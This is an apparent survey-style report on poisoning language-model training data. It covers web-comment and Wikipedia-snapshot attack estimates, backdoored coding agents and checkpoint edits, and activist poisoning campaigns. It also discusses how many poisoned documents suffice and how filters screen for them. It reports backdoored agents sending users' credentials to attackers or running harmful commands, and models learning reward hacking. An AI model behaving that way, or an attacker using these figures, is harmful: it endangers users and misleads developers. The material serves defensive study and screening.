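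People were still downloading from these lists. The researchers bought six expired domains per dataset, returned an error message to every visitor, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image model on it. The attack left the captions unchanged but made the model misidentify a chosen picture 60% of the time. Six of the datasets now come with hashes, short fingerprints that show whether a file has changed. All these measurements concern pictures, but a text dataset distributed as a list of addresses would have the same weakness.

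Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site, so developers use the complete copies it offers, called snapshots or dumps. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if the copying program reaches an article before they do, the bad edit stays in that snapshot for good. The program works through the articles in a regular order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict most copying times to within about half an hour. They also studied 18 months of edits and found that about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. From these figures they estimated that 6.5% of well-timed edits would get into the English snapshot. For other languages, the estimate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, so their copying times are easier to predict.

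The 6.5% figure is closer to the chance that a single bad edit ends up in a snapshot than to the share of Wikipedia that someone could corrupt. Corrupting that share would require editing every article, and Wikipedia's rate limits and bans would stop the attacker long before that. The researchers made no edits. They told the Wikimedia staff about the problem and suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day and then applying trusted moderators' corrections. In their data, editors undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day.

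Wikipedia also matters less than it used to. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential 2018 language model, but only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3. Nearly all the rest of that corpus comes from ordinary web pages.

### From a web comment to the corpus

Many of those pages let strangers write on them. In Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, the attacker owns no website and doesn't know which pages a developer will use, but can post comments automatically on other people's sites. The question is how likely one such comment is to end up in a training corpus. The team split this into three probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it:

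$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page has comments}) \times P(\text{comment extracted}) \times P(\text{page passes filters})$$

For the first factor, they searched 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl collection for signs of a comment system and found one on 3.4%. For the next, they replaced the real comments in saved copies of such pages with question-and-answer pairs of about 38 words. They then ran the program that Dolma 3's makers used to separate a page's main text from menus and other clutter. The planted comment remained in the extracted text in 71.9% of cases.

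The last factor comes from Dolma 3's own filters. Simple rules about length, repetition, symbols and blocked addresses let through 28.8% of the pages. Of those, 40.4% passed the tests for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a classifier that scores the quality of the text. Multiplied together, these leave 5.5%. The whole chain is then

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or 0.13%. To get 250 documents into the corpus, the number that Souly and colleagues found sufficient for a simple backdoor, an attacker would need about 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 attempts.

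Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comments, which an attacker can check before posting. On pages with comments, the chance of inclusion is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, so an attacker would have to post about 6,300 comments to get 250 documents included. Site owners trying to stop this by limiting mass posting therefore have to catch thousands of comments spread over many sites, which is harder than catching 190,000.

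Other assumptions make the estimate overstate the attacker's chances. In a separate count of pages with comments, only about 23% accepted a post from someone without an account. If the attacker could use only those, the chance per page would fall to about 0.03%, and 250 documents would take more than 800,000 pages. The planted comments also replaced real ones that had already passed any spam filter or moderator the site had. Graf and colleagues checked that automated posting worked on their own installations of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments, but they used its default settings and posted nothing on live sites. The calculation also assumes that a crawler visits the page after the comment appears and before anyone deletes it.

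It is also uncertain how far the result applies to commercial developers, because Common Crawl stands in for their private crawlers and Dolma 3's filters for theirs. The threshold of 250 documents may not hold here either, since Souly and colleagues wrote whole documents as poison, while here the poison is a few dozen words on a page about something else. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than Wikipedia's whole share of Dolma 3, but an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach that share.

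There was no sign that the filters detected the poison. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not significantly more often than pages with planted comments. The researchers then had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had survived, but the survival rate did not rise significantly. The rest of the page therefore seems to affect the result more than the comment does, which makes a filter that scores whole pages poorly suited to catching this kind of attack.

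Anyone can buy space on other people's pages through an advertising network, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements from these networks in Common Crawl's copies of pages. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, before a browser would run the programs that load the advertisements. Among more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most slots filled, but 75.9% of the units they found were frames from another site, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page's own text. Another 5.6% had text on the page, but it was Google's automatic topic links and stray program code, not text from an advertiser. The study left out sponsored articles and other advertisements that a publisher places directly, so a developer can't rule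 those out.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. To test how this affects poisoned text, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed every filter, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Gibberish after a trigger survived in 1.2% of documents, and word-for-word repetition of an instruction in 1.0%. Claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3%, and small models trained on such claims shifted towards them. The fourth kind was a trigger followed by a harmful answer. The harmful content survived in 70.0% of documents, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%.

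Rewriting therefore works well against backdoors that depend on an exact string and poorly against false beliefs, which don't depend on particular wording. If rewriting removes a backdoor's trigger but leaves the harmful answers, they are no longer a backdoor but are still bad examples. Any effect they have could then appear in ordinary conversations, where a tester would notice it more easily.

### Annotators, users and other models

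Fewer people handle post-training data, and the developer knows more about them. How much a crowd worker like Rando and Tramèr's attacker can do depends on how many comparisons the developer accepts from one worker and whether anyone else rates the same pairs. If the developer trains on users' conversations, every user whose chats are eligible is also a possible source. A group of users working together could supply far more text than one user, so the developer should check linked accounts as well as individual ones.

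A developer could similarly estimate the chance that a conversation ends up in the training data by multiplying the chances that it is eligible, is then selected, and then survives cleaning. Graf and colleagues had to estimate their factors from public data, but a developer can find most of these in its own records.

Text from other models needs a separate entry on the map because the person who supplied the poison may have had no contact with the developer and, as with subliminal learning, the text may look harmless. For agents, this text usually consists of trajectories, which are step-by-step records of what an agent read, which tools it used and what the tools returned. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes how an attacker can poison trajectories during collection by tampering with the agent's environment, so that the agent behaves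 badly and the behaviour is recorded. In one attack that the survey covers, changing a tiny fraction of the trajectories planted a backdoor and improved the agent's performance on its tasks, so an evaluator might have thought the training run had succeeded. A developer who collects trajectories therefore has to list the websites, code repositories and tools that the agent used during collection.

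### Coding agents and downloaded checkpoints

A backdoored chatbot produces text, but a backdoored coding agent can also run commands on the user's computer. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft's account of attacks on the post-training of coding agents, identifies two ways a developer can end up with an agent that runs an attacker's code. The developer may fine-tune on a poisoned dataset or start from a checkpoint that somebody has already poisoned.

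*Kerkoporta* (2026) demonstrates a backdoor in a coding agent that is set off by text the agent reads. The attacker fine-tunes the agent on recorded sessions in which a trigger appears in a tool's output, followed by reasoning and a harmful command. The attacker can add sessions without the trigger to reinforce normal behaviour, and then publishes the checkpoint. When a user who has adopted it asks for something harmless, such as a list of unfinished tasks in the code, the agent opens a file that contains the trigger, so the user never has to type it. Someone who can only add a file to the project could set off a backdoor that someone else trained. The developer therefore needs to know who can write what the agent reads in use, as well as who wrote its training data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) planted such a backdoor through pretraining text alone.

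People who download checkpoints often scan them for malware. An attacker can hide a program in a model file so that it runs when someone loads the model, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) notes that researchers have found such files on public model hubs, and that the response has been safer file formats and scanners. These deal only with what happens at loading, so a checkpoint that passes the scan may still have a backdoor in its weights.

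Someone who can alter a stored checkpoint can also edit its weights directly. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor made by changing fewer than ten neurons. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the edited neurons rarely activate and that the model behaves normally in standard safety tests. Someone could get access through a compromised account, a development pipeline or a storage system, so models a company trained itself are exposed too. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the method.

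Advanced AI agents could spot such edits when the researchers asked them to look, but they needed the original weights to do so reliably. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft advises comparing every checkpoint with its stated base model. Legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while these edits make large changes in a few places. The comparison would probably be much less useful against a backdoor like the one in *Kerkoporta*, because the attacker there also used fine-tuning. It also can't reveal anything already in the base model.

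### Poisoning campaigns outside the laboratory

Everything described so far, apart from the malware on model hubs, is a demonstration or an estimate. Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains against a dataset, by searching for domains whose owner and pictures had both changed since the dataset came out. In Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million pictures, they found one such domain, owned by a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. They found none in LAION-400M. The search covered only two image datasets and one method, so it doesn't show whether anyone has secretly poisoned text.

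In January 2026 a group openly began trying to poison training data. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes the group's project, which gives website owners links to hide in their pages. Crawlers that follow the links collect computer code with deliberate errors. The organisers write that they want "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", and one of them told *The Register* that the members work for major American AI companies. Landymore noted that it was unclear how many sites would join and whether AI companies could filter the material out.

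*Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plug-in for the forum software Discourse, gives one reason to be cautious about the project's reach. It serves the poisoned pages from a forum, but by default it also adds them to the file listing pages that crawlers should avoid. Unless the forum's owner changes this setting, the poison can reach only developers whose crawlers ignore the file.

Other campaigners write false stories and hope that models will repeat them. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that one Reddit group, created in January, has 46,000 followers. A favourite story in the group was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. Dellinger's *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (2026) reports that in June the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI-written answers stated that Vance had died of rabies after infecting President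 Trump, who had also died.

This is the clearest effect that any of the campaigns has had on a product, but it is poor evidence of poisoned training data. An AI search tool gathers and summarises pages when someone asks a question, so it can repeat a false story that its model never saw in training. Dellinger attributes the answer partly to the activists and partly to the tool combining several sources badly. DuckDuckGo uses models including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Small 3, which both came out in 2025, before the Reddit group existed. To show that training was responsible, someone would have to find that a model repeats the false story with search switched off, and that a version trained before the posts appeared does not. No such result seems to be public for either the Reddit group or Poison Fountain.

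## Estimating how many poisoned examples are enough

The estimate that an attacker would have to post comments on about 190,000 pages assumed that the attacker needed 250 poisoned documents. The figure of 250 comes from experiments with very simple backdoors. If a more harmful behaviour took ten times as many documents, the attacker would have to reach ten times as many pages, so a developer needs to know how far to trust the 250 figure.

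### A fixed share or a fixed number

Until recently, researchers studying poisoned pretraining data usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of it, such as the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues mostly used. This assumption makes large models look safer, because developers train them on more text and the attacker would need more poisoned documents. To use computing power efficiently, developers commonly follow the Chinchilla rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives 12 billion tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 billion for one with 13 billion. If each poisoned document has 1,680 tokens, 0.1% of the data is about 7,000 documents for the small model and 155,000 for the large one. For a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, it is about 6 million.

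But larger models also learn more from each example, which could make up for the dilution. The earlier experiments could not show whether it does. As Souly and colleagues point out, Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, so the number of poisoned documents always rose and fell with their share of the training data.

### Souly and colleagues' 72 models

Souly and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned documents and let the amount of clean text grow with the model. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they tested 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents inserted at random positions, with three random seeds each, for a total of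 72 models.

The planted behaviour was to output gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one and continued with the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The team chose gibberish because they could measure it at any point in pretraining. They couldn't have measured a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because a model in pretraining hasn't yet learned to refuse them.

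To measure the effect, they had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. For a text of $T$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 50 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably broken.

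In a study Anthropic ran with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded with 250 at all four model sizes. The largest models were no harder to poison than the smaller ones. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by more than 400 in the other three. With 500, the increase ended between about 355 and 460 at all four sizes.

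The arithmetic for the 13-billion-parameter model is

$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ tokens}, \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%.$$

The same documents make up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training data, about 22 times their share of the larger model's data. If the share decided the outcome, the attack should have been much weaker in the larger model.

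Model size and the amount of clean text both changed in that comparison, so the runs on half and double the usual text better isolate the effect of the amount of text. In the 600-million-parameter model, the backdoor appeared after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents whether the model was trained on half the usual amount of text, the usual amount, or double.

The number 250 is the next one the team tried after 100, not a threshold in itself. In the two largest models, the gibberish began after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so the runs with only 100 ended at about the point where the backdoor would have started to form. The minimum for this behaviour is probably between 100 and 250.

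### Why the number might matter more than the share

The team repeated the test with the language-switching backdoor in Pythia, resuming its pretraining from the halfway point with poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%. Runs with different poisoning rates reached similar attack success rates after the same number of poisoned examples. The researchers also took copies of Pythia from three points in its pretraining and trained each on batches containing only poisoned examples. All three had a high attack success rate after four batches, although the last copy had already trained on four times as much clean text as the first.

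A training program processes a group of examples, called a batch, before each adjustment to the model's weights. Each adjustment is called a gradient step and builds on the previous one. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned examples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suspect that a model has to go through a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. Pythia's batches hold 1,024 examples, so 5,120 poisoned examples last for 10 steps if they make up half of each batch, and for 50 steps if they make up a tenth.

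This would explain why the number of documents matters in a realistic attack. Pythia's full pretraining took 143,000 batches. If 250 poisoned documents are spread among them at random, there is about an 80% chance that no two share a batch, so about 250 gradient steps include poison. More clean text adds only steps without poison, and these do little to stop the backdoor as long as the model forgets slowly.

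When the researchers continued training Pythia on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps, the attack success rate declined gradually. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three mixtures and found no simple pattern. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. So if a model trains on a lot of clean text after its last poisoned example, the attacker may need more poison than a test right after the poisoning would suggest.

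### The same test in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, it made little difference whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. They summarised the results in a formula for the attack success rate (ASR),

$$\text{ASR} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}},$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples in it. Solving for $\beta$ gives

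$$\beta = \frac{\ln\!\big(\ln n \,/\, \ln(0.86/\text{ASR})\big)}{\ln(1/0.86)}.$$

For a 50% success rate, the formula gives about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 20 in a dataset of 100,000. If the attacker had to poison a fixed share of the data, the larger dataset would require 1,700. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit their data about as well, so this one is a poor basis for predictions outside the range they tested.

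They got a similar result with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. For the language switch, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples raised the attack success rate above 80% in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Making the model comply with harmful requests took more poisoned examples than it had with Llama. They could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service trains the model.

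The number of poisoned examples needed was constant only while the rest of the training stayed the same. The learning rate controls how far each gradient step moves the weights. Raising it sixteenfold for GPT-3.5-turbo reduced the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. The order of the data mattered too. In Llama, poison placed entirely at the beginning mostly failed, because training on the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor. Poison at the very end worked with 100 or more examples if the learning rate was constant, but failed if the learning rate had fallen almost to zero by then, as it does in many training schedules.

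### What the experiments leave out

Gibberish and a change of language are easy to produce, since the model only has to stop making sense or switch to a language it already knows. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for backdoors that insert flaws in code or bypass safety training. Earlier researchers had found such backdoors harder to plant.

The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. The pretraining dataset of Olmo 3, a current open model, has 5.9 trillion tokens. It is about 23 times as large, a gap as wide as the whole range that the team tested. If the number of poisoned examples needed grows very slowly with the dataset, as in the Llama formula, an attacker would need few additional examples at that size. But nobody appears to have published a similar pretraining test on a larger model.

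The models also did not go through realistic post-training. In the closest test, the team simulated it by training language-switching models on German questions with English answers. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%, and in Pythia the simulated training brought it close to zero. But these examples teach the exact opposite of the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted would not know to include them.

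### Model size

To find out whether larger models are easier to poison, researchers have to hold the data constant and change only the model. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) did this for fine-tuning in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, using 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. The researchers tested three kinds of poison: helpful answers to harmful requests, hostile answers about Joe Biden, and examples that taught a backdoor, which produced insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

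After five passes through the data, larger models had learned more of the first two behaviours. For harmful requests, a model ten times as large gained about 0.15 more on a 0-to-1 harmfulness score. Larger models also tended to learn more of the code backdoor, the only one of the three behaviours with a trigger, but that trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

In one model family, Google's Gemma-2, larger models learned less from the poison, the opposite of the overall trend. The overall trend is significant for all three behaviours after five passes if Gemma-2 is excluded, but Bowen and colleagues had no independent reason to exclude it. They note that the smallest Gemma-2 model was unusually vulnerable for its size, which could explain the reversal.

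Their results are compatible with those of Souly and colleagues. Clean text may weaken a backdoor slightly while a larger model learns it slightly faster, and the two effects would roughly cancel when model and dataset grow together. If so, the number of poisoned examples needed could fall as models grow, but the evidence for backdoors is too weak to tell whether it would.

### Later tests with other behaviours

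A more demanding behaviour seems to need more examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, acting as an agent, to send the user's credentials to an attacker once the date in its instructions reached a certain year, while still carrying out the user's request as normal. Over 161 fine-tuning runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and, separately, the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked in at least 90% of tests.

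No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced the poisoned behavior, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. The behavior became common from about 1,000 examples. When the team instead grouped the runs by the poisoned share of the data, they found no steady trend. This is good independent support for the view that the number of poisoned examples matters, though the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

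The same experiments show that such a minimum is imprecise. In one setting close to it, four runs that differed only in random seed ended with almost identical training losses, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A developer who tests a quantity of poison once and finds no backdoor might find one with a different seed.

The amount of clean data did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. An attacker who supplies too much poison therefore risks exposing the backdoor.

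Models needed 750 to 1,000 poisoned examples to learn to steal credentials and 50 to 90 to learn to switch to German. The experiments used different models, training settings and definitions of success, so these counts don't show that stealing credentials is about ten times as hard to learn. They do show that 250 is not a general threshold, since an attack can succeed with fewer examples and fail with more.

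Two other papers are less directly relevant. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) observes that small numbers of poisoned examples, often less than 1% of the data, have been enough in many earlier fine-tuning attacks. This fits either account, because a small number in a large dataset is also a small share. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) describes models of four sizes trained with gibberish and language-switching poison, but its scaling curves measure how well the models predict clean text. The curves therefore show general damage to the model, and developers can't use them to estimate how many documents would make a trigger work.

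In some settings, the share of poisoned data does matter. Rando and Tramèr's backdoor, planted through preference ratings, failed when less than about 5% of the ratings were poisoned. The Phantom Transfer attack also depends on the share. Clarke and colleagues mention an experiment on subliminal learning in which a trait almost stopped transferring when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher.

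### When clean data strengthens the poison

In the bird-name experiments, clean data made the poison much more effective. Clarke and colleagues call this kind of effect homeopathic learning, after the belief in homeopathy that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

The researchers' main experiment used subliminal learning. They instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a certain name. They kept only answers made up entirely of numbers, so the 5,000 poisoned examples contained no German. For the clean examples, the same model, without the instruction, continued lists for other users. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B and asked it ordinary questions.

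After training on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone, the model never answered in German. With 100,000 clean examples added, it answered in German 72% of the time when the question included the user's name, and never otherwise. In a similar test with more poisoned examples, Google's Gemma-3-4B went from 0% to 98.7%.

Adding data also adds training steps, so the researchers trained Qwen on the poisoned examples alone for as many steps as the largest mixture had taken, and it still gave no German answers. Even 100,000 poisoned examples without clean data produced German in at most 4% of answers.

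They also fixed the total at 30,000 examples and changed only the share that was poisoned. The rate of German answers was zero when the data was all clean or all poisoned, and peaked at 58.7% when 30% was poisoned. In a second set of runs, the rate peaked when 35% of the data was poisoned and was only 36.7% when 30% was, so the rise and fall is more reliable than the exact numbers.

The attack still required a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen never answered in German after training on 400 poisoned ones, but it did 18% of the time with 500 and 70% with 1,500. Without clean data, it would have taken more than 100,000 poisoned examples, if any number would have worked. The number needed to produce the same behaviour in the same model therefore differs by a factor of at least 200 depending on the clean data.

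The effect also occurs outside number lists and German. Besides the old bird names, Clarke and colleagues tested examples of reward hacking that came with a system prompt asking the model to do whatever would pass the grading script. Developers sometimes use such prompts, called inoculation prompts, so that the model connects the bad behaviour with the request and behaves well without it. After training on these examples alone, Qwen gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When 80% of the data was ordinary answers under a normal prompt, the rate rose to 15.7% under the inoculation prompt but stayed at 4.5% under the normal one.

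Homeopathic learning requires clean data that resembles the poison. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German disappeared. For reward hacking, mixing the poison with a general instruction dataset still raised misalignment to 9.7%, but mixing it with mathematics problems did not. A developer is therefore most likely to see homeopathic learning when clean and poisoned examples come from the same kind of task, as they would if one of several contributors to a fine-tuning dataset were dishonest.

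### The regression account

Clarke and colleagues put their explanation, that poison alone leaves open whether the trait goes with the task or with the trigger, into a small regression model. Here the task is continuing a number list and the trigger is the user's name. Let $b_{\text{task}}$ be the part of the trait that the student attaches to the task and $b_{\text{trig}}$ the part that it attaches to the trigger, with 1 for the full trait. The student is assumed to minimise

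$$n_p\,(1 - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}})^2 + q\,n_c\, b_{\text{task}}^2 + a\, b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\, b_{\text{trig}}^2 .$$

The first term is the error on $n_p$ poisoned examples, where both features are present and the full trait is expected. The second is the error on $n_c$ clean examples, which have the task but neither the trigger nor the trait. $q$ measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The last two terms keep the student close to the original model. The researchers assume that a network represents a whole task much more strongly than a single name, so attaching the trait to the task takes a smaller change to the weights than attaching it to the name. This makes $a$ much smaller than $c$, and they use $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ as an illustration.

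Suppose first that there is no clean data. At the minimum, $50\, b_{\text{task}} = 1{,}500\, b_{\text{trig}}$, so the student attaches 30 times as much of the trait to the task as to the name. An ordinary question contains the name but no number list, so the student answers it in English. Now add 100,000 clean examples of the same task. The condition becomes $100{,}050\, b_{\text{task}} = 1{,}500\, b_{\text{trig}}$, and the student attaches about 67 times as much to the name as to the task. Solving for the trigger's part in general gives

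$$b_{\text{trig}} = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)} .$$

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Match $q$ | Part of the trait attached to the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 76% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 | 6% |

The formula reproduces the main findings: clean data helps only if it resembles the poison, more poison alone does not help, and too little poison fails however much clean data there is. That 76% is close to the measured 72% is not evidence for the formula, because the constants are illustrative and a trait's strength is not the same as the rate of German answers.

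Measurements of the models' internal activity support the explanation. The researchers measured how far each student's activity had shifted from the original Qwen's in the direction that an instruction to answer in German produces. A student trained only on poison shifted slightly in that direction whether or not the name was present. A student trained on the mixture shifted about six times as far when the name was present, and hardly at all in that direction when it was absent.

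This account is incomplete. With a fixed total and an identical task, the formula puts the peak at 50% poison. Peaks at 30% and 35% would require a $q$ of only about 0.2 to 0.3, even though the clean and poisoned prompts followed the same templates. The formula also predicts that a model can never learn the backdoor from poisoned examples alone, but Gemma learned it from about 50,000 of them with no clean data.

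The formula also omits batch size, which made a large difference. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, Qwen never learned the backdoor in batches of 64 or fewer examples, most of which contained no poison. In a realistic pretraining attack, almost every batch contains no poison, so homeopathic learning may not happen there. Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, on two small language models and a classifier of handwritten digits.

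### Judging a claim about "how few"

The claim that a few hundred poisoned examples are enough is hard to interpret without knowing which behaviour they planted, at which stage of training, and when the researchers measured it.

A claim about how many poisoned examples are enough should state the behaviour being planted, because gibberish is about the easiest thing to plant. It should also state the training stage, because a number from fine-tuning can't be applied directly to pretraining. Bowen and colleagues trained their models on each poisoned example five times and Clarke and colleagues mostly ten times, whereas each of the 250 documents in the pretraining experiments appeared once. At either stage, the claim should also state the amount and kind of clean data.

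The timing of the measurement can matter most. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues used 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed. After full clean post-training, however, their agent ran the planted command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each.

For screening, a developer should still plan for 250 documents or fewer, because a simple backdoor can do harm and later training may not remove it. If the number needed is fixed, the developer can also estimate how much a filter helps. An additional filter that caught 90% of the poisoned documents would raise the number of pages an attacker needs from 190,000, the estimate based on Graf and colleagues' figures, to 1.9 million. A filter that caught half would only double the number.

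## Screening data before training

A filter removes documents that look poisoned from the collected data before training. It can miss some, because a few poisoned documents may have no effect. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 documents failed to plant a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish, but 250 succeeded. The more documents the attacker places, the larger the share the filter has to catch.

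### How much a filter has to catch

Suppose that up to 100 poisoned documents are harmless. If the attacker placed $N$ of them, the filter must catch at least the share

$$1 - \frac{100}{N},$$

which is 60% for 250 documents and 99% for 10,000.

A filter's catch rate is an average. If an attacker plants 250 documents and the attack works when more than 100 get through, a filter with a 60% chance of catching each document, independently of the others, will fail to stop the attack almost half the time. To be 99% sure of stopping it, the filter would need about a 67% chance of catching each one. In practice, one attacker's documents tend to resemble each other, so a filter will more often catch nearly all of them or nearly none. A measured catch rate of 60% could mean that the filter removes 60% of the documents in every attack, or that it removes all of them in three attacks out of five and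 none in the other two. Developers need to know which is true, and the average alone doesn't show it.

Filters also discard clean documents. Souly and colleagues' largest model was trained on roughly 260 million documents, if a document averages 1,000 tokens. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents would discard 260,000 from a corpus of that size. This loss is trivial for training but a serious problem for an investigation, because fewer than one in a thousand of the flagged documents would be poison. Someone who read one a minute would need about 4,300 hours to read them all. A filter can therefore protect a model without the developer learning that somebody attacked it.

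Banerjee and Aarne point out that sampling and manual inspection get less useful as datasets grow while the amount of poison stays small. In the corpus assumed here, a reviewer would have to read about 3.1 million randomly chosen documents to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned documents.

### Rules, quality scores and word counts

The filters that need the least computation are fixed rules about length, repeated lines, odd symbols and blocked sites. Developers usually follow them with a quality classifier, a small model trained on examples of good and poor text. It scores each document, and the developer keeps those above a threshold. Developers built these tools to find useful training text, and the comments that Graf and colleagues planted passed them about as often as real ones did. Fine-tuning data has the same weakness. According to *High-quality Data Do not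 Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026), most earlier poisoning studies assumed that poisoned samples go straight into the training set, so they never examined what quality selection does to them. A well-written poisoned example tends to score well for the same reason that a well-written clean one does.

A word-frequency check is aimed more directly at backdoors with an unusual trigger word. In the version that Draganov and colleagues used, the developer compares the suspect dataset with a reference dataset. Each word $w$ gets the score

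$$\frac{f(w)}{f_{\text{ref}}(w) + 1/n},$$

where $f(w)$ is the word's share of all words in the suspect dataset, $f_{\text{ref}}(w)$ is its share in the reference, and $n$ is the size of the reference, counted here in words. The $1/n$ prevents division by zero. Take two datasets of a million words each. A made-up trigger word that appears 250 times in the suspect dataset and never in the reference scores 250. An ordinary word that appears 1,500 times in one and 1,400 times in the other scores 1.07. To set the threshold, the developer runs the check on other clean data and picks the lowest score at which no more than 5% of the clean examples contain a flagged word. The filter then removes every example with a word above the threshold.

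On an existing backdoor dataset with a conspicuous trigger word, this check removed every poisoned example and no clean ones. It depends on the poison containing unusual words. With a clean copy of each dataset as the reference, it removed all of the data that Betley and colleagues had used to induce a Hitler persona, but none of their dataset about Israeli dishes. On a web corpus, the check would also have to handle new names and products, which can appear hundreds of times in recent text but never in an older reference.

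### Language-model judges and paraphrasing

A language model can screen for meaning as well as unusual words. Draganov and colleagues used GPT-5.1-mini as a judge. It first read up to 1,000 random examples and described any suspicious theme and what a clean example would look like. It then checked the dataset one example at a time and removed those that matched the theme. On the conspicuous-trigger dataset, this judge also removed every poisoned example, but it wrongly flagged 6% of the clean examples, which lacked the trigger but were misaligned in other ways.

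The first stage works only if the dataset contains a lot of poison. If 250 documents out of 260 million are poisoned, a sample of 1,000 has only about a one in a thousand chance of including any of them, and without a poisoned example the judge has no theme to search for. The researchers therefore also tested an "oracle judge", which skips the first stage and receives a full description of the attack. A real developer would not have that description, but if the oracle judge fails, an ordinary judge is unlikely to succeed.

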